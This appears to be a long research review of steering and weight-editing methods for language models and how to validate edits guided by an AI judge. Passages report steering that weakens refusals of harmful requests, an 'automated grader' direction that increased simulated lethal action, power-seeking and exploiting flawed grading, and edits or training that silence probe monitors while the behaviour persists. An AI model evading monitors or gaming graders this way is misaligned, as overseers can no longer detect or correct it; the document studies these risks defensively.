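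The results also changed when the models wrote freely. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which came from a steered model. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the edit meant to reduce it seems to have made it slightly worse. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings. The analysis also excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 under steering for refusal or hallucination. Excluding them was reasonable for scoring the traits, but an answer that never ends is itself a serious side effect, which the judge's scores do not reflect.

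### The safety cost, and a repair

Steering for a benign purpose can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li and Kasneci tested this by trying to get around the refusals of three models. Steering raised the average success rate of these attempts from 24.5% to 35.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing the model's known refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little, leaving the averages at 33.6%, 18.8% and 10.8%. Refusals seem to depend on several directions, and the best-known one isn't necessarily the one an edit disturbs.

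Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction to remove. If *r* is that direction, with length 1, the repaired vector is

*v** = *v* − (*v* · *r*)*r*

The repair removes the component of the steering vector *v* that lies along a direction *r*, then rescales the result to the original length of *v*. For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and *r* is (0, 1), removing the component gives (3, 0), and rescaling gives (5, 0). Training adjusts *r* so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the original did. It must also preserve the edit's intended effect and not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

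The averages fell to 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3%, below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. The repair also worked against kinds of attempt not used in training. This is strong evidence that much of the loss of safety isn't a necessary result of the intended effect.

After the repair, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards a trait kept only about 75% of its effect. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous were up to about 4 points higher than with the original vectors. The repair did little for general abilities, which it was not designed to protect. Llama's GSM8K score, for instance, was 3.3 to 6.8 points below its unsteered level with the original vectors and 3.9 to 7.2 points below with the repaired ones.

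### Steering towards an automated grader

In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a direction that had no obvious connection to harm. They wrote 270 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one version that a script would verify its answer and in the other that a human would evaluate it. The direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of prompts, and they applied it at a single layer.

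Steering towards the automated grader made the model more likely to choose lethal action or corporate espionage in simulated workplace scenarios. The model also sought more power and killed more often in text adventures, and it gave more answers on TruthfulQA that it could identify as false. Steering towards the human grader generally had the opposite effects.

Blackmail, however, became slightly less common in one scenario, and so did deception and manipulation in the text adventures. Refusals of harmful requests showed no clear change. Three tests of sycophancy gave results that the researchers treat as less certain. The model flattered about as much as before or less when they steered it towards the automated grader, and more when they steered it towards the human one.

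The sycophancy result shows how a judge could recommend a harmful edit. If this direction were a candidate for reducing flattery, a judge scoring only flattery might give it a good mark, and that mark would not reflect the violence in the simulated workplace.

The evidence comes from one vector, one layer and one fairly small model, and the researchers describe the work as an early update. A reader who repeated some of the tests found that the vector mixes who grades the answer with whether the grade depends on exact correctness. When the reader separated the two, the violent actions were mostly associated with the emphasis on correctness, while exploiting flawed grading instructions was associated with the contrast between machine and human graders.

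The reader also tested a random vector. At a strength of 0.1, reversing the original vector's sign changed the rate of lethal action from 54% to 88%, while reversing the random vector's sign changed it only from 66% to 72%. But both vectors changed the rate of leaking secrets by 16 points, in opposite directions. At a strength of 0.3, the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points. The result for lethal action at low strength is therefore fairly convincing, but the results for leaking and for stronger steering could partly reflect general disruption.

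### What nobody asked the judge to score

A judge with a rubric for flattery measures only flattery, so its score contains no information about whether an edit also changed the model's arithmetic or refusals. This gap is separate from a blind spot and would remain even if the judge made no mistakes.

The gap matters more when the score also guides the edit, because the search can then worsen anything the score doesn't measure. In one test on Llama, Li and Kasneci removed both constraints and trained the repair only to restore refusals. Judged only on harmful requests, the resulting version would have ranked best, with the lowest rate of harmful answers, but its false refusals rose by 50 points.

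Careful researchers add safeguards, but each one covers only what it measures. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, rescale a small share of a model's weights so that the model stays honest when told to lie. They choose the weights by comparing activations, then use a judge model and a simple keyword rule to choose settings such as the edit strength. They accept a setting only if perplexity rises by less than 15%, honesty under instructions to be honest falls by less than 5 points, and the model doesn't simply start favouring "true" or "false". In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit raised the share of honest answers under instructions to lie from 31.0% to 87.7%.

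These conditions rule out broken text and some false successes, but they could miss a loss of mathematical ability. The edits in Raj's study raised perplexity by 6.63% on average, well under a 15% limit, but the average GSM8K score fell by about 10 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also checked helpfulness and the ability to follow harmless style instructions for a second edit, against sexist answers. These added checks can only catch problems that someone thought to test for.

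Developers can easily mistake a few extra checks for broad coverage. Suppose an edit changes a third of the other 66 behaviours in the side-effect matrix, and a developer checks five of the 66 at random. The developer has about an 87% chance of finding at least one side effect, but under an 8% chance of checking the most important one.

A longer rubric would help the judge only with behaviours that can appear in the answers it reads. Comments on business plans rarely contain long calculations or responses to dangerous requests, so a judge could score all 1,000 of them on 67 behaviours and still miss a change in how the model handles either. The developer would need different prompts as well as a longer rubric.

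## Is editing riskier than prompting or fine-tuning on the same judgments?

The developers of the business-plan assistant could use the judge's labels without editing the model. They could fine-tune the assistant on the 700 comments that the judge passed, or write several prompts asking for frank criticism and keep the one the judge scores best. The judge's blind spot would affect both methods. Fine-tuning would teach the assistant to write the sober flattery among those comments, and the winning prompt might make the assistant calmer but no franker. Editing is riskier only if it does harm that these alternatives would not.

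### What editing has in its favour

A steering vector for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, while full fine-tuning can change all 8 billion weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) presents steering as local and reversible, but notes that few studies compare it with fine-tuning. Developers can delete a prompt as easily as a steering vector, but they can't turn a prompt up or down by 10%, as they can a vector.

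Working on a model's internals can also help when a judge finds little to act on. OLMo 3, an open model, becomes more sycophantic during a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check those pairs for sycophancy. It flagged more of the rejected answers than the preferred ones, and less than 1% of the data overall, so filtering with it would have removed almost nothing.

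Instead, they computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy and ran the same training with a penalty whenever that direction influenced the model's preference between two answers. The model kept nearly all of the stage's benchmark gains, while its sycophancy (how often it changed a factual answer after the user objected) stayed close to its earlier level. Filtering the data with a probe, changing the reward and adding a special prompt during training all did about as well as lowering the learning rate. The successful method is a kind of fine-tuning, not an edit, but it worked because the direction contained information the judge couldn't find in the text.

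The same study weakens another argument for editing, that people can inspect what changed. A language model labelled the tokens that most activated the sycophancy direction, and most of its labels described formatting and sentence boundaries. The tokens looked much like those for random directions, so someone who had inspected the sycophancy direction would have had little idea what it did.

### Activations that no prompt produces

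Steering usually produces activations that no prompt could. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a realistic model, the probability that a randomly steered activation exactly matches one from any prompt is zero. But even a tiny, harmless change would almost certainly fail to match, because prompts can be listed one by one while vectors vary continuously. The risk therefore depends on how far steering moves the activation.

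According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it is added to. If the two are equally long and perpendicular, their sum is 41% longer than the original activation and points 45 degrees away from it. The later layers may never have processed a similar activation in training.

The path an edit takes matters as well as its distance. If the activations for the seven days of the week form a rough circle, a straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the inside, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight pushes with ones that follow the curve, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones.

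It is less certain how much harm an edit does in practice by moving activations out of their usual region. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that ability declines as activations leave that region, so it isn't independent proof of the decline. Fine-tuning also moves activations, but unlike a calculated edit, it corrects the model's output on real text at each training step.

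### Removing the signal that a monitor reads

Some developers monitor a model for bad behaviour by running a probe on its activations. An edit can stop the probe's warnings without stopping the behaviour, because it directly changes the activations being measured. In the earlier two-number example, steering moved an answer from (4, 3) to (0, 3). If a monitor downstream of the edit raises an alarm whenever the first number exceeds 2, the alarm stops, whether or not the answer is still flattering. The danger is greatest when the edit and the monitor are built from the same judge's labels, because they then tend to use similar directions.

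Information can also remain in a form that the monitor can't detect. Suppose a photograph of a bird on water gives activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and one of a bird on land gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no linear probe can separate them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for water and −1 for land, and later layers can compute something similar.

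Fel and colleagues found this in the image model DINOv2. While training it to classify birds, they applied LEACE, a method that makes the average activations for the two backgrounds equal. At that layer, AUROC for detecting the background fell to 0.44 with the original monitor and 0.59 with a newly fitted linear probe, both close to chance. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and within two layers linear probes could detect the background again. The model could still use the background, but someone relying on the original monitor would have had reason to think it couldn't.

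In language models, the closest evidence comes from training against a probe:

- *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when the probe stayed fixed, the training loss could fall to zero while the model went on complying with harmful requests. Updating the probe throughout training made the model safer, and new probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards.
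- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the original probe stayed useful after training on preferences, but that the model partly evaded it after supervised fine-tuning.
- In the sycophancy experiment by Fel and colleagues, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe detected sycophancy perfectly throughout.

The fixed-probe result is the feared outcome, in which the probe stops flagging the behaviour but the behaviour stays. However, training can find a way around a probe over thousands of steps, which a single edit can't do, so it is still a hypothesis that a one-off edit guided by a judge would have the same effect. The evidence also shows that fine-tuning carries this risk when a probe supplies the training signal. Fine-tuning on judge-approved text is less likely to disable the monitor directly, because it doesn't target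 the monitor's direction.

### Twenty-three methods against a prompt

The broadest comparison is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It tests 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including two kinds of prompt, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The task is to make a model include a given concept in its answers. For each of 500 concepts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without.

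Of the 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2, and eleven measure side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to jailbreaks. Another measures how well the effect carries over to other languages, and the last two measure how much a method depends on the amount and choice of training data. The researchers express each side effect as a share of its metric's range and average all eleven, so a combined score of 0.12 means that the side-effect metrics got worse by an average of 12% of their range.

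On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by DeepSeek also caused greater side effects. Narrower tests can give a different impression, as they did for A-PSR, which learns a steering direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token to imitate a prompt's effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reported that a version of A-PSR beat prompting on their trait measure in all three models they tested. In SteerScope, A-PSR also beat the prompt on concept expression, with a gain of 1.30 points on Gemma-2-9B, but its combined side-effect score was 0.12.

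The result doesn't depend much on treating the eleven side effects as equally important. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method had both stronger expression and smaller side effects than the prompt. When they put most of the weight on a few metrics, this held in 89% of weightings for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

They also took methods built on English data and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the gains and losses for Gemma-2-9B, in points on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column refers to a combined score for expression, relevance and fluency.

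| Method | Gain in expression, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Combined gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by DeepSeek | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 83% |
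| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

The intended effect mostly carried over, but for most methods the answers drifted further from the question. Differences were larger on the smaller model, where the DeepSeek prompt kept all of its combined gain, A-PSR and LoRA kept 92%, full fine-tuning kept 68% and the difference of means kept only 46%.

Fine-tuning was no safer than steering in this test. With both kinds of fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B expressed the concept less than it did with the DeepSeek prompt, and its answers lost more relevance. Fine-tuning also needed more data. With 24 training examples per concept, LoRA's combined gain was 0.09 and full fine-tuning's was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR. The DeepSeek prompt gained 1.06 without any examples. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it on only 20 concepts, and its figures are less certain. Prompts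 can be heavy-handed too. The fixed prompt told the model to include the concept even where it made no sense, and the model's answers became much less relevant.

SteerScope tested only two small models, both from 2024. GPT-4o-mini rated concept expression, relevance and fluency, and it agrees only moderately with people on such scores. Seven of the eleven side effects have answer keys or automatic checks, so the evidence on damage is firmer than the evidence on the intended effect. The task also suits prompting, because models can easily mention a topic on request. Flattery is different because a model may keep flattering even when instructed to stop.

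### Turning a steering vector into an edit

Sun and colleagues designed Steer2Edit, published in February 2026, to cause fewer side effects than ordinary steering. It calculates its changes to the weights as follows:

1. Compute a difference of means, *v*, for the attention output and the feed-forward output of each layer.
2. For each head or neuron, calculate *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's average output. A positive *g* means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour.
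3. Calculate the size of the edit, λ = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − *c*, 0) / *d*. The researcher tunes the cutoff *c* and the scale *d*.
4. Change the component's weights so that it adds more of *v* to its output, or less if λ is negative. The change is largest on inputs where the component already writes strongly along *v*.

With *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.3, a head with *g* = 0.5 gets an edit of size 1, one with *g* = 0.26 gets an edit of size 0.2, and one with *g* = 0.1 gets none. If a judge's labels tilt *v* towards tone, this bias affects both which components are edited and what the edit adds to them.

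Sun and colleagues report that Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning, when accuracy on unrelated tests was matched. They measured refusals under two kinds of attack, whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and the number of reasoning tokens. A judge model, QwQ-32B, labelled the answers used to make the truthfulness vectors but didn't score the edited model's truthfulness, so its mistakes could weaken the edit but wouldn't hide that weakness from the test.

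"Matched" here means compared with other edited models. Compared with the original models, the edits sometimes cost a lot of general ability, which the researchers measured as average accuracy in mathematics, coding and common sense:

| Model and aim | Target score, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refusing jailbreaks | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
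| Llama-2-70B, refusing jailbreaks | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusing jailbreaks | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

The edit to Llama-2-7B also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering led to a similar rate of needless refusals (65.8%) but stopped far fewer attacks than the edit, refusing 60.5% of them.

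The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel the 408 answers behind Llama-3-8B's truthfulness vectors to see how much the judge mattered. The two judges agreed on 83.8% of them. Claude rejected 55 answers that QwQ-32B had called truthful and accepted only 11 that QwQ-32B had rejected. Truthfulness rose to 50.6% with Claude's labels, compared with 53.1% with QwQ-32B's, but general ability was 66.3%, slightly above the original model's. Changing the judge mattered more for the side effects than for the intended effect. The test covered only one model, and nobody checked which judge was right.

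### Which comparisons are fair

The comparison between Steer2Edit and ordinary steering is reasonably fair, because both use the same kind of contrasting examples and are evaluated on the same tests. But results depend on the settings. In SteerScope, a method called AUSteer could change 10 units and had almost no effect. When Sun and colleagues let it change 2,000, it raised refusals in Llama-2-7B to 87.5%.

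Their comparison with fine-tuning is much less fair. Steer2Edit used both sides of each contrast, while the fine-tuned models were trained only on the positive side. For safety, the positive side contained only refusals, and the negative side contained the helpful answers to harmless questions. A model trained only on refusals would likely refuse too much, as these did. A fairer comparison would fine-tune on both sides, for example by training the model to favor one over the other. Sun and colleagues also don't report a comparison with prompting, which did best in SteerScope.

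SteerScope gives a reasonable measure of how well the methods work with good examples, but it doesn't test how a judge's mistakes affect them. Its steering and fine-tuning methods learned from examples that DeepSeek wrote on request, while the prompts needed only a description of the concept. Both editing and fine-tuning would pick up the errors in a flawed judge's labels. If Claude was right about the 55 disputed answers, about a fifth of the 277 answers that QwQ-32B labeled truthful were false, and fine-tuning on all 277 would train the model to imitate the false ones too.

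Prompting avoids these errors only if nobody uses the judge to write or choose the prompt. Using the judge to pick the best of 100 prompts raises the same problem as using it to pick the best of 100 edits. A fair test would therefore give every method the same labels and let the judge choose among the same number of versions of each. People would then rate the winners at a similar level of the intended effect. The winners would also go through the same tests for side effects, which Ong and colleagues could only partly forecast.

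Until someone runs such a test, a plain prompt written before anyone has seen the judge's scores is the safest thing to try first. Editing carries two risks of its own, unusual activations and a disabled monitor, but there is no good evidence that it is riskier overall than fine-tuning on the same judgments.

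## How can an edit be checked without relying on the evaluator that guided it?

Suppose the developers of the business-plan assistant have tried a plain prompt, found that the assistant still flatters, and decided to edit it. They can keep using the judge, but before they trust the edit, they need evidence from sources that wouldn't repeat the judge's mistakes, such as human readers or an answer key. They should plan these checks early, because several lose their value once the developers have seen the results.

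| Step, in order | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and the stopping rule | Picking whichever result looks best afterwards | A claim that defines the behaviour badly |
| Use separate data and judges for labelling, selection, tuning and final scoring | Luck in one sample, and the quirks of one judge | Mistakes that all the judges make |
| Compare with matched random components and with shuffled labels | Effects that almost any edit of that size would have | Components that change only the judge's score |
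| Repeat the selection on resampled and relabelled data | A choice that depends on a few examples or on one judge | A stable choice made for the wrong reason |
| Score the edited outputs with people, answer keys or programs | The guiding judge's blind spot | Whatever the readers also overlook, and rare failures |
| Test capabilities that someone else chose | Side effects the editor didn't think of | Side effects that neither person thought of |
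| Release the edit in a form that is easy to switch off | Problems that appear only in real use | Harm done before anyone notices |

### Before anyone sees a result

A claim about an edit should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. Instead of "the edit reduces flattery," a researcher could predict that the share of comments on new plans that readers find flattering will fall by at least 5 percentage points, when readers don't know which version wrote each comment, and that good plans will get as much encouragement as before. Writing this down forces the researcher to decide whether calm approval of a bad plan counts as flattery. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument for the whole field in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), which recommends testing such work on objective tasks connected to concrete safety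 goals.

The stopping rule sets how many comments people will read and how many versions of the edit the researcher may try. Without one, the researcher may be tempted to keep reading until the result looks good. If a researcher checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, an edit with no effect has about a 14% chance of seeming to have one, instead of the usual 5%. Methods that combine human and judge labels have the same problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of them assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer methods relax this assumption.

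The researcher then divides the plans into four sets, one each for labelling, selection, tuning and final scoring. If the assistant comments on each plan several times, all the comments on one plan should go into the same set. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of comments that guided the edit.

A separate judge is harder to arrange because it helps only where its errors differ from the first judge's. In the business-plan example, the first judge missed 100 comments that calmly approved of bad plans. A second judge that catches 5 of them will agree with the first almost everywhere and add very little. One that catches 60 is much more useful, even if it also raises some false alarms. A second judge should therefore be assessed by the share of the first judge's misses that it catches, and measuring that share requires some human labels.

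If the developers have only one good independent source, they should save it for the final score, because no later step will catch a mistake there. A mistake in labelling or selection usually produces a poor edit, which an independent test can expose. Retesting with the judge that guided the edit removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of the judge's blind spot.

### Edits that shouldn't work

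A matched random control applies the same edit, at the same strength, to randomly chosen components, with the same number in each layer. It also helps to match how active the components usually are, since halving the activations of 20 very active neurons disturbs the model more than halving those of 20 less active ones. One random set isn't enough, because it might be unusually harmless or harmful. With 19 sets, the chosen neurons would have a 5% chance of beating all of them if the choice were no better than random.

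The shuffled-label control tests the method rather than the final list it produced. The researcher randomly reassigns the judge's labels and repeats every later step, including selection and tuning. If the real search tried 15 edit strengths and kept the best, the shuffled search should do the same, because otherwise it has fewer chances to produce a good result by luck.

Both controls can make a bad edit look good if the judge that guided the edit also scores them. Neurons that make comments calmer will beat random neurons on that judge's scores, and real labels will beat shuffled ones. Human readers should therefore score at least part of the comparison.

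Next, the researcher repeats the neuron selection on random halves of the data, then on data relabelled by other judges or people. The five-step protocol that Cavus and colleagues applied to the H-Neurons includes such a resampling test. Relabelling is also needed because if the original judge responds to tone, its labels will lead to much the same neurons being selected from every half. If the selected neurons differ, the researcher should also compare the effects of the edits, since the new neurons may be close substitutes for the old ones.

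### Why the judge's old error rates don't fit the edited model

Suppose the edit works, but only moderately, and the true rate of flattery falls from 40% to 30%. The remaining cases are subtler, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Its specificity, the share of honest comments it correctly passes, stays at 0.95. The share of comments it marks is

judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

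Suppose an edit reduces the true rate of bad outputs from 40% to 30%, but also reduces the share of them that the judge catches from 90% to 50%. The judge wrongly flags 5% of good outputs both before and after the edit. It therefore flags 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39% of all outputs before the edit and 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 18.5% afterwards. The flagged rate falls by 20.5 points, about twice the real fall of 10 points.

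A researcher who knows that the judge makes mistakes might correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from medical screening, which rearranges the formula above:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is 0.135/0.85, or about 16%, when calculated with the sensitivity measured before the edit, which is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 18.5%. With the sensitivity measured after the edit, it is 0.135/0.45, or 30%.

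Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of true cases changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They would stay the same here if the edit removed obvious and subtle flattery in equal proportion. An edit guided by the judge is unlikely to do that, because it targets the flattery that the judge can recognise.

The same failure occurs with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The shared rates didn't fit because this judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus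 specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In the flattery example, this number falls from 0.85 to 0.45.

Fiedler compared two separate models, but comparing an edited model with its original poses the same problem. The researcher therefore needs human labels for a random sample drawn from all of the edited model's own outputs, not just from the comments that the judge marked.

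### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Once people have read some of the edited outputs, the judge can still add precision. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses both kinds of label:

estimate = average judge label on the *N* outputs that only the judge read + average of (human label − judge label) on the *n* outputs that both read

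Suppose the judge labels 10,000 comments from the edited assistant and marks 18.5% as flattery. People and the judge both label another 400. People mark 120 of these as flattery and the judge marks 74, so the judge's rate is too low by 46/400, or 11.5 percentage points. Adding this to 18.5% gives an estimate of 30%.

This method doesn't require the judge to be accurate. If the judge labelled comments by flipping a coin, the second term would still correct its average, and the only cost would be a wider margin of error:

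95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (human − judge)/*n* + variance of judge/*N*)

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the *N* outputs − judge's average on the *n* outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human labels. In this example, it is about 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it.

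Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of each method and prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. Applying their formulas to the flattery example, with 400 human labels and 10,000 judge labels for each version of the assistant, gives these margins:

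| Method | Margin before the edit | Margin after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.8 points | ±4.5 points |
| Correction with freshly measured sensitivity and specificity | ±3.1 points | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.8 points | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.6 points | ±3.8 points |

The judge helps a lot before the edit but only a little afterward, when the researcher most needs help. On the edited model, the older correction is worse than ignoring the judge, even when it uses the right sensitivity, because it divides every sampling error by 0.45, which more than doubles it.

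Model labels have also reduced the need for human labels in practice. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports an example from Amazon, where adding a Claude model's labels to 30 human ones reduced the standard error of a search-quality measurement by 21%, about as much as using 48 human labels instead of 30. In a live product, 100 human labels were enough to identify the best of three systems, and a later trial with customers confirmed the choice.

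The method is valid only if both sets of outputs come from the same source. Human labels on the original assistant's outputs or on unusually easy plans don't meet this condition. Even with proper sampling, a small set of labels can mislead. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, just outside the interval.

The method also treats the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that if the labels are wrong, the method measures the judge's agreement with the annotators instead of its accuracy. If the readers had noticed only 100 of the 120 flattering comments, the estimate would have been 25%, with a similar margin of error. The paper shows how to correct for known human error rates, but only if people and the judge make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful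 here because subtle flattery probably fools both.

The developers can reduce this risk by using known answers for part of the test. They could write plans with a fatal flaw, such as a sales forecast larger than the entire market, and ask readers only whether the assistant's comment mentions it. Readers can agree on this more easily than on whether a comment is flattering. If the assistant also had to score each plan, a program could check whether the score falls when the flaw is added.

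### How many labels are enough?

The number depends on the margin of error the developers can accept. The next table assumes a true rate of 30%, a specificity of 0.95 and so many judge labels that only the human sample limits precision. The last two columns use PPI++.

| Margin of error | Human labels only | With a judge of sensitivity 0.5 | With a judge of sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 323 | 232 | 92 |
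| ±3 points | 896 | 644 | 255 |
| ±2 points | 2,017 | 1,448 | 573 |

Comparing two versions takes more labels because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 30%, the developers need people to label about 350 comments from each version, or about 170 if they also use PPI++ with plenty of judge labels. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% with human labels alone takes about 1,470 comments from each version. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human label, detecting the larger fall without a judge would cost at least $700, and detecting the smaller one would cost at least nearly $3,000.

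Published figures can look more encouraging than this. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate there is zero, and a rate can't be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. That width isn't a good target for common behaviours.

A small test can miss rare failures. If an edited model produces no dangerous answers in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing none in 300 trials. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* trials, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

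This rule assumes that whoever checks the outputs recognises every failure. If a judge catches only half of the dangerous answers and flags none in 300 trials, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be 2%.

### What people added in one steering study

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, from September 2026, repeated its main comparison using human raters. The researchers steered a small Llama model's answers to climate questions towards one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations. The steering directions for these values overlap heavily, so steering towards one value also pushes the answer towards others, which the researchers call spillover.

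Their correction combines the directions so that moving the activations along one doesn't also move them along another. Suppose two directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding 1 unit of the first also moves the activations 0.8 units along the second. Adding 2.78 units of the first and subtracting 2.22 of the second moves them 1 unit along the first and none along the second.

A DeepSeek judge compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question and chose the one that gave more emphasis to a named value. The net effect is how often the steered answer won on the target value minus how often it won on the other three. The correction raised this from 5.9 to 14.0 points. (Simply telling the model to emphasise the value scored 16.9, a difference from the corrected method that could be due to chance.)

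People then made 240 of the same comparisons without knowing which answer was steered. On items about the target value, they chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On items about the other values, they chose it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it. The human ratings therefore support the claim that the correction strengthens the intended effect, but they don't show that it reduces spillover.

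The researchers describe this as the same pattern that their judge found. The overall advantage is the same, but its source isn't:

| Who compared the answers | Increase on the target value | Reduction in spillover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 points | 3.4 points |
| People | 18 points | None (2 points more) |

Ties may explain part of the difference. The DeepSeek score counts a tie as half a win, while the human figures count it as no win. If people chose the unsteered answer more often after the correction, spillover in the human results might have fallen had ties counted as half a win. Reporting how often the unsteered answer won would show whether it did.

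The human sample is also small. The percentages for the target value are 16 of 49 items and 7 of 47, so the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. The researchers excluded one of five annotators, whose labels barely correlated with the judge's or the other annotators'. The exclusion is reasonable, but annotators who are meant to check the judge shouldn't be kept or dropped based on whether they agree with it. The remaining annotators had a kappa of 0.51 with the judge, and the three who rated everything had a kappa of 0.41 with one another.

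Even so, the human ratings added information that more model judges might not have. GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave the corrected method nearly the same net score (15.3 and 15.4 on the items both judged). Without the human ratings, that agreement would have looked like strong confirmation of the whole result.

### Capabilities, and a release that can be undone

Someone other than the person who designed the edit should choose the capability tests and keep them private until the edit is final. For the business-plan assistant, a good set might include long calculations, messages from distressed users, dangerous requests and plans in other languages. The written claim should include limits on acceptable damage, like those in Raj's study. If the edit fails and the researcher revises it, the next version needs new tests because the researcher now knows the old ones.

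The first release should use steering or run-time scaling where possible, since both are easy to undo. If the edit has to change the weights, the developers should keep the original model ready to run. They can send a small, random share of users to the edited version and have people read comments from both versions. They should also decide in advance which results would end the trial. A monitor built from the guiding judge's labels shouldn't be the only warning system, because the edit may have disabled it.

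### Testing the method on a planted behaviour

Nobody knows the full cause of an ordinary model's flattery, so nobody can be certain whether an edit targeted it. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, then having people or AI agents investigate the model without being told what the behaviour is. The automated SHIFT experiment used a simple version of this idea, since the researchers had created the link between gender and profession themselves.

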